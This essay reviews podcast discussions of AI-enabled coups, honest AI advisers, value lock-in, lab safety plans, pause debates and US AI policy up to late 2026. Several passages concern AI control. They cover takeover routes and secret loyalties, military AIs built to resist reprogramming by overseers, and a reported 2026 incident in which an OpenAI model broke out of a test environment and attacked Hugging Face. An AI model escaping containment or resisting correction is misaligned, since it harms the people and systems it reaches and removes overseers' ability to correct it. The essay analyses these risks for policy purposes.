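Wiblin pointed out that the usual rule for autonomous weapons, that they should follow human instructions, could make a coup easier. If every machine obeys the same general, that general can take over the country. Shulman therefore wants military AIs to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to. They would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise a plotter could remove the refusal first.

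Shulman would have rival factions audit these AIs together and require a large supermajority to approve their rules. Courts would have to deal with violations very quickly. He even suggests holding elections more often, since a society changing ten or a hundred times faster than today's could be transformed within a single term. That would be very difficult in the US, where Wiblin thought it would take a constitutional amendment.

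But people often disagree about which orders are illegal. Shulman notes that in Latin America, presidents, congresses and supreme courts have sometimes disagreed about who was in charge until the army picked a side. An AI army would also have to pick a side, or follow rules that anticipated the dispute. If it got this wrong, its resistance to reprogramming could stop the rightful government from correcting it. Shulman accepts that his safeguards depend on solving alignment first, which means getting AIs to reliably have the goals that people intend.

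Mowshowitz doubted that countries could keep AI out of their armed forces. He thought the US would lose if China put AI in charge of its drones and the US didn't. When Wiblin suggested that the two countries could agree not to deploy such weapons, Mowshowitz replied that both would still do enough research to deploy them on "five seconds' notice". Shulman hoped for general disarmament but thought a ban would last only if somebody could stop any country from breaking it.

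The podcast returned to this subject when Wiblin (2025) interviewed Tom Davidson about how a few people could use AI to take over a country, a threat Davidson had also written about with colleagues that year. Davidson describes three routes: turning an existing army against the state, building a private AI-controlled force, and using AI in elected office to dismantle checks and balances.

Shulman's plan for AIs that refuse illegal orders would work best against the first route. It would do little to stop a private force, because the people building one wouldn't install his rules. An elected leader might gain a lot of power through orders that are each legal, so courts and supermajorities would matter more in that case. Davidson also warns that somebody could give AIs secret loyalties during development, which would make any of these plots harder to notice.

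### The case for AI advisers

Shulman is much more hopeful about advice. He imagines people consulting AI advisers for forecasts and policy advice, and being able to check whether the advisers are honest. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says such advisers might have prevented or shortened.

Shulman starts with the years before COVID-19, which did more than $10 trillion of damage. The 1918 flu had already shown that a pandemic could be that bad. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing $10 trillion, the average loss is $100 billion a year. Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending up to about that much on prevention, including better systems for detecting new diseases. An adviser whose calculations everybody trusted would have made this harder for politicians to ignore.

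When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down the danger, because they might be blamed for causing a panic. Shulman thinks an AI adviser could have reversed this incentive. An official who followed its advice to raise the alarm could point to that advice if anyone complained.

He makes a similar point about the US. Early in the pandemic, its public health agency, the CDC, bungled its own COVID test while preventing others from testing. An adviser could have told President Trump how much this might hurt his chances of re-election. Later, the government paid for mass production of vaccines before it knew whether they worked, but Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. Politicians were afraid of looking foolish if a vaccine failed. If everyone could have seen that an honest AI recommended the gamble, politicians would have had more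 to fear from turning it down.

This is an attractive idea, but Shulman has the benefit of hindsight. An honest adviser in early 2020 would have given probabilities, and events it gave a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. Its advice would protect politicians from blame only if voters understood this, and they would probably need to see a long record of good forecasts first.

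One of Wiblin's objections was that some social questions might be unanswerable without experiments, however clever the AI. Shulman replied that some people already forecast much better than others, so there must be room for improvement.

Wiblin also doubted that people would listen. Shulman thinks the advisers could do a lot of good even if most people ignored them. Leaders who want to stay in power have a reason to listen, and the 5% of voters who take the advice seriously can decide an election.

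A harder objection is that politics is about power. Wiblin asked whether Trump's opponents would have used their own advisers to find out how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that most of the public would be appalled, and that such tactics work mainly because voters blame the wrong people. Honest AI could help them see who was responsible. This is a good answer when everyone wants the same outcome, such as an end to the pandemic, but a weaker one when two groups want different things, because accurate forecasts could help each defeat the other.

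People would also need to know which AI to believe. Shulman suggests that conservatives and progressives, or Americans and Chinese, could each build an adviser with experts they trust. If the advisers all gave the same answer, that would be good evidence for outsiders, just as it is reassuring that scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. But advisers trained on much of the same public text could learn the same mistakes from it, or even from the same poisoned documents. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if their builders had used different data.

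### How to train a forecaster

Developers can train a model on data that stops in 2021, have it make predictions about 2022, and reward it for accurate ones. Shulman said early attempts with language models hadn't produced very good forecasts. He expected models to improve but pointed out a difficulty in training them.

Suppose developers want to test how well a model trained on data up to 2002 can forecast the following years. If they correct its prediction about whether there will be a recession in 2008, they also give it a clue about unemployment and health in those years, so its later forecasts will look better than they should. Similarly, if a model with only the knowledge of 1900 learns from its mistakes in predicting quantum mechanics, its prediction about nuclear weapons will no longer rely only on what was known in 1900.

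Shulman would get around this by training on events that are mostly independent, such as what happens next year to each of a million workers. Developers could then save the big historical events for testing. The model still couldn't learn about recessions nearly as well as it could learn Go, since it can play millions of games but there is only one world economy. In the first half of the interview, Wiblin had questioned how much even a vastly larger brain could improve on human forecasts of the distant future. Shulman's training method doesn't remove that limit, so an adviser could be much better than today's experts and still be unsure about the events that matter most.

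He hopes to extend the method to moral and philosophical questions, where nobody can simply check the answer. Developers would first find rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then apply them to harder ones. He models this on a reform in scientific publishing. Only about half of the studies in leading journals may hold up when other scientists repeat them. Some journals now agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results, so researchers have less reason to choose the most exciting analysis afterwards. Studies done this way hold up much better.

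AI advice seems most promising for checking the factual claims in moral arguments. Shulman points out that people used to oppose letting women into certain professions by claiming that women didn't want to join them, but if that were true, there would have been no reason for a ban. An AI could expose that kind of mistake. It is much less clear whether good reasoning about facts would also settle a disagreement about values alone.

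### Value lock-in

The same technology could also stop people from changing their minds. Value lock-in is the use of AI to fix a set of beliefs or rulers in place so that later evidence or opposition cannot change them.

Shulman doesn't think many people would buy an AI that openly promised to lie to them. Even the Soviet Union's official newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people like news that flatters their side. Someone who is certain of a religion or political creed might notice that honest AI weakens people's commitment to it, and ask for an AI companion that helps them stay faithful. Early on, such a companion might stop its user from thinking about how it works.

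AI would also make propaganda easier to produce for views that few experts hold. Hardly any scientists are willing to argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but AI could produce endless polished arguments for it. Wiblin was hopeful because most people he knew would hate to close themselves off from contrary evidence. Shulman agreed that this was encouraging. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world, though he thinks it could also make things much worse.

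He is more worried about governments that impose this on their citizens. If Iran's ruling clerics saw that some AIs weakened people's faith while others strengthened it, they would probably choose the second kind, then use it themselves and become more extreme. Or a ruling party might use AI to raise its members' scores on a test of loyalty. Shulman notes that the Soviet system ended partly because Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top even though he thought much of it was terrible. A party that selected and shaped its members this way might never again have a leader with such doubts.

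When Wiblin asked how to prevent this, Shulman suggested research into how these delusions arise, so that at least some dictators would avoid developing them by accident. Companies could also refuse to let governments such as North Korea's use their models for propaganda. But that works only while the company controls access, and a dictatorship can run an open model on its own computers.

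## What companies, their staff and governments should do

Even if an AI company is able to refuse to serve a dictator, it could still lose control of its own models. On 1 February 2024, Wiblin asked Mowshowitz how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to keep AI safe once it was smarter than people. Mowshowitz thought none of them would be ready if AGI came within the next few years.

### The companies' safety plans

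OpenAI relied partly on its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which planned to have each model help align a slightly more capable successor until one could do alignment research better than people. Mowshowitz was delighted that OpenAI had admitted its current methods wouldn't work on systems much smarter than humans. But he told 80,000 Hours that an AI able to do alignment research could also research how to make AI more powerful. Leike agreed that this would be precarious, and hoped to direct as much of the AI's work as possible towards alignment. That would work only if OpenAI resisted the pressure to use the AI for other things, and if alignment didn't take much longer than making AI more powerful.

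OpenAI also had a Preparedness Framework, which set levels of dangerous capability that a model could not pass without extra safeguards. Mowshowitz called it a good first draft, but mainly objected that it put too little emphasis on what a model might do before release, while staff were still training and testing it. For example, a model that could talk people into almost anything would be dangerous to its own testers.

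He was right that a model could be dangerous before release, but he overestimated the precautions companies would take. He assumed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be foolish enough to connect a model to the internet during training once it might be dangerous. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview with Mowshowitz, the test environment had internet access and nobody looked at it for a week.

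OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than four months after Mowshowitz's conversation with Wiblin. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to products. Mowshowitz had named this as one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework, but the April 2025 version no longer tracked persuasion as a category of danger and let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

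Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was much better at this than the others. Its staff were frightened of causing a catastrophe, it invested heavily in alignment research, and it had a team whose whole job was to show how its plans could fail. It also had a responsible scaling policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. He was still confused about whether the company did more good than harm, because a third strong competitor could make the race worse. He said that to justify its existence, Anthropic had to either build AGI safely or show whoever built it how to do so safely.

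Anthropic first applied the policy's stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't good enough. That August, Mowshowitz still rated Anthropic above OpenAI but below the minimum he considered acceptable.

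Google DeepMind said so little that he couldn't tell whether it was very responsible or not responsible at all. As far as he could see, its short-term plan was to "be Google", a company with so many lawyers and managers that it would be slow to release anything risky. He learned nothing from this about what happened during training. Wiblin feared the lawyers would make the company even more secretive as its models improved. But the month after the episode came out, Google DeepMind published its own Frontier Safety Framework, which set capability levels that would trigger extra precautions.

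All three plans mainly address misalignment and the deliberate misuse of AI. Wiblin also asked about structural problems, such as surveillance, military coups and the rights of digital minds, which he suspected deserved a larger share of any additional funding because fewer people understood them. Mowshowitz didn't want to divide up a fixed budget when society could spend far more on all of them. He judged work on today's harms partly by whether it would create rules and habits that help with worse harms later. He thought misuse gets attention in Washington because national security officials already know how to think about a terrorist with a biological weapon.

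He didn't think perfectly obedient AI would be enough either. Competition would still push people to hand over more and more decisions to their AIs, until humans no longer controlled much. In 2026, he described this as a choice of poisons, because a group that controlled AI could stop the competition but would hold enormous power, and without such a group nobody could steer what happens. He had no solution, and he complained that people tend to rule out the danger they understand and hope the other one isn't real.

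### Whether worried people should work at these companies

Mowshowitz told Wiblin that 80,000 Hours' advice on working at AI companies was very wrong. Wiblin replied that 80,000 Hours mostly called the question complicated, because people whose judgement he trusted disagreed completely about it. Both men thought a real safety job at one of these companies could be reasonable, but they argued about jobs that make the models more capable.

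Wiblin first argues that a company that builds leading AI systems may be the best place to learn how they work. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one extra person speeds up capabilities by a smaller proportion than they could later speed up safety. Someone who works on capabilities at OpenAI for a few years and then switches to safety might therefore do more good than harm.

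Mowshowitz disputed nearly every step. He guessed that at most about 2,000 people in the world were building the most advanced models. He said the companies hired everyone good enough, so a recruit would add to the work without taking anybody's place. People could learn plenty at AI companies that weren't advancing the frontier. After several years of stock options and enthusiastic colleagues, recruits at the leading companies might no longer want to switch to safety work. If they did, they would join a larger field in which one more person mattered less.

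Wiblin's argument can still hold when the frontier teams are small, if the safety teams are smaller still. He asked Mowshowitz whether it would be a good trade for OpenAI to hire one more person to build GPT-5 and one equally able person for Superalignment. Wiblin suspected it would, but Mowshowitz guessed it wouldn't, because safety researchers across the field share their work while OpenAI's capabilities team was setting the pace alone. Neither was sure, so the practical case against taking the job depends heavily on whether people actually switch.

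Mowshowitz's moral objection doesn't depend on that. He thought people shouldn't do serious harm now in the hope of doing good later. In his example, it is acceptable to fly by private jet and pay to offset the carbon, but not to fly by private jet to get rich, intending to campaign on climate change afterwards. He didn't treat this as an absolute rule, and he accepted that it wouldn't apply to anyone who thinks building more powerful AI is good.

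Wiblin saw the value of such a rule, because without one people could excuse almost anything. But he had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry worked and then used that knowledge at a campaign group. He said he would find such a person amazing, though he wouldn't know whether they were crazy or brilliant. Mowshowitz said that just imagining it made him feel sick.

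They also discussed whether people worried about AI could have influence by working at AI companies. OpenAI's employees had helped decide the outcome when its board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and if everyone worried about AI stays away, only the unworried will have a say. Mowshowitz answered that colleagues wouldn't believe a warning about AI from someone who helped build it every day. He expected such people to keep waiting for the right moment to speak and never find it. Wiblin agreed that this was common, but thought minds were easier to change about AI than about meat, because the evidence was still coming in. Leike's departure counts against Wiblin here, because if the head of a safety team couldn't get his way at OpenAI, a new engineer probably wouldn't.

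Some people who fear AI think slowing the companies would gain little, because chips keep improving and a delay in software leads to a bigger jump later. Mowshowitz gave this some weight, but pointed out that better models also increase demand for chips, and that anyone who thought only hardware mattered should be trying to slow hardware down. Wiblin would have liked to see hardware slowed, though he admitted to owning shares in several chip companies.

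By the end, Wiblin still thought a capabilities job could be right for some people, though he was sceptical of the usual claims about influence. Mowshowitz thought taking one was indefensible for anyone who shared his fears. He has since softened towards Anthropic. In 2024, he said people could reasonably consider working there if they investigated the company themselves and were ready to quit. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, from 2025, he said working there was "clearly" a good idea compared with doing basically nothing, but that several other organisations would probably be better choices.

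### When to pause

A pause is a voluntary or enforced halt to training more powerful AI models. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause. Neither guest was campaigning for one, though their reasons differed.

| Question | Mowshowitz, February 2024 | Shulman, around the start of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Would a pause now be good? | Yes, if everyone joined in | Probably not, unless it bound all the great powers |
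| When would it matter most? | When AGI is close | When AI is automating AI research |
| Should people campaign for it now? | Some should, so that the plan is ready | It should be far down the list of requests |

Pause AI is a protest campaign that tells companies to stop building dangerous AI. Mowshowitz hadn't joined, and he thought the chance of a pause within six months was close to zero, but he was still glad that somebody was protesting.

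Wiblin objected that by the time the public wanted a pause, the same support could go toward something less costly, such as a huge increase in alignment research. Mowshowitz replied that governments in a crisis use whatever plans are already available. They can't suddenly produce thousands of trained researchers, but they can tell companies to stop, provided somebody has worked out how to enforce it. He wanted a "pause button" to exist even if nobody meant to use it soon. Wiblin thought the main obstacle was the lack of a clear demonstration of danger that ordinary people could understand.

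Shulman didn't sign the 2023 letter, though he agreed with a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told 80,000 Hours that his main question was what people would do with the time a pause gave them. Once AI is automating AI research, having six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter enormously, and the evidence of danger would be much clearer. A pause in 2023 would have used up people's willingness to stop at a time when stopping would achieve less.

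A voluntary pause could also make things worse, because the companies most worried about AI would stop and the least worried would catch up. The halt proposed in the letter covered training large models but not building chip factories or data centres, so a country that paused alone would likewise lose some of its lead and have less room to be careful later. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for dropping its commitment to stop training, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on.

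Shulman thought a pause would greatly annoy people who don't fear AI, while making AI only slightly safer or even less safe. He would rather ask politicians for more alignment research and for the power to supervise companies that cut corners. The best outcome, in his view, is a binding agreement among the great powers to control the pace of progress when AI is close to automating its own development. The next best is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend extra months on safety. He most fears a close race between companies.

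Mowshowitz's point about preparation is the best reply to this, and Shulman's own forecasts strengthen it. If a few months can matter that much, governments won't have time to notice the change, negotiate a treaty and work out how to check compliance. They might not even see the change, since it could happen inside a company using models it hasn't released. This is a strong argument for working out the treaty and the checks in advance, and Shulman also wants governments to build up their ability to intervene. It is a weaker argument for pausing early. The remaining dispute is whether loud demands for a pause now make a later one easier or use up goodwill that it will need.

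Mowshowitz has moved towards Shulman's view of timing. In August 2026, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would actively support slowing the leading companies if AI was about to automate AI research on a large scale, or if misuse became impossible to contain. Otherwise, he thought ordinary precautions should come first, though nobody was taking enough of them.

He also suggested that governments could limit the computing power that goes into training as AI makes researchers more productive, and perhaps limit how much a company may use a model before releasing it. He admitted that he had thought about the second idea for only thirty seconds. He thought delaying public releases wouldn't help much, because companies could keep using their unreleased models to build better ones.

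He argued that people would lose little by having to use AI that is three months behind the best, because they would get the same benefits three months later. The loss is serious only if progress is so fast that three months makes a huge difference, and in that case there is good reason to slow down. The argument works well for a short, fixed delay, but he conceded that people reasonably fear one that drags on for decades.

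By then, many employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in favour of slowing progress. Anthropic and OpenAI issued statements of support, though Altman didn't sign. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. In autumn 2026, a public campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Shulman had expected political support to grow as AI became more impressive, and so far it has, though no binding agreement has followed.

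### The 2023 executive order

Both guests liked Biden's executive order on AI. Most of it dealt with ordinary matters such as privacy, discrimination and jobs, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Mowshowitz thought one clause mattered more than all the rest. It required any company that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model to tell the government what it was doing and what safety precautions it was taking. Owners of very large data centres also had to report.

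The order didn't require the precautions to be adequate. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could reply that it was training a giant model and would give it to everyone to see what happened. But the government would at least know about the project, and the clause established that it had a legitimate interest in such projects. The threshold was just above the estimated size of the largest existing model. He thought this was wise, and that advocates who had proposed a limit a thousand times lower had made a big mistake, because it would have covered GPT-4. He dismissed critics who called the order a ban on mathematics, because writing a memo would be a small burden for a company that could afford so much computing.

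Shulman liked the reporting rule because it let the government see what was coming and step in later, without slowing AI or making a later pause harder. Mowshowitz was also pleased that the government was trying to hire people who understood AI, though he found some of the required reports a waste of time. In July 2024, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had finished every task due within 270 days on schedule.

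The order was one of several reasons for Mowshowitz's optimism in early 2024. Governments had agreed that computing power was the one thing they could practically monitor. Congressional hearings had been serious and surprisingly nonpartisan, and Senator Richard Blumenthal had gone from asking about jobs to warning about much worse. Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and China had attended. Mowshowitz thought China's weak models and strict rules showed that it wasn't putting speed above everything else.

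That last argument is less convincing now, because the best openly available models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones. Even in 2024, weak models from China were poor evidence of restraint, since Mowshowitz himself said that Chinese developers were struggling to train good ones.

### US policy since then

Mowshowitz expected Trump to repeal the order if he won the 2024 election, mainly because Biden had signed it. Trump did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That July, his administration published an AI Action Plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's emphasis on export controls and other protections against foreign adversaries. By the end of the year, Mowshowitz was no longer optimistic. He thought Nvidia had gained too much influence over the White House, and his most urgent goal was to stop the US from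 selling advanced chips to China. Labenz reported that Mowshowitz's estimate of the risk of catastrophe had, if anything, risen slightly.

But Mowshowitz had also called Trump a "viber", a man without fixed principles who might change his mind when the public mood changed. Events in 2026 partly support this. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that called for cooperation with companies to protect computer systems from attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported. The order also required a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor.

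The government also acted forcefully in June, when it used export controls to take two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had improved security. Yet it kept its review framework secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Shulman and Mowshowitz had both hoped that visibility would come before intervention, but the government intervened while outsiders couldn't see the standards it was applying.

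On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

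The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems, the kind of pre-release failure that Mowshowitz thought the companies had neglected. Audits were on his 2024 list of what governments should require. But a company that hires its own auditor under a voluntary agreement can decide how much to show, and the agreement does little to prevent the close race Shulman feared.

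Mowshowitz said in 2024 that only Congress could do something more substantial, and that the election would prevent it from acting that year. Nearly two years after Trump returned to office, Congress still hasn't passed a major law on advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), the three main proposals would all let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither the MONITOR Act nor Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws.

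The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what Mowshowitz now wants. It would make developers liable when their models harm others without being instructed to, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. In August, he had argued for strict liability because lawmakers are too slow to correct a bad rule about training methods. As an easy first step, he also wanted an exemption from competition law so that companies could test each other's models and agree on safety measures. The draft has one Republican backer, which is modest evidence that AI may stay out of party politics, as he had hoped.
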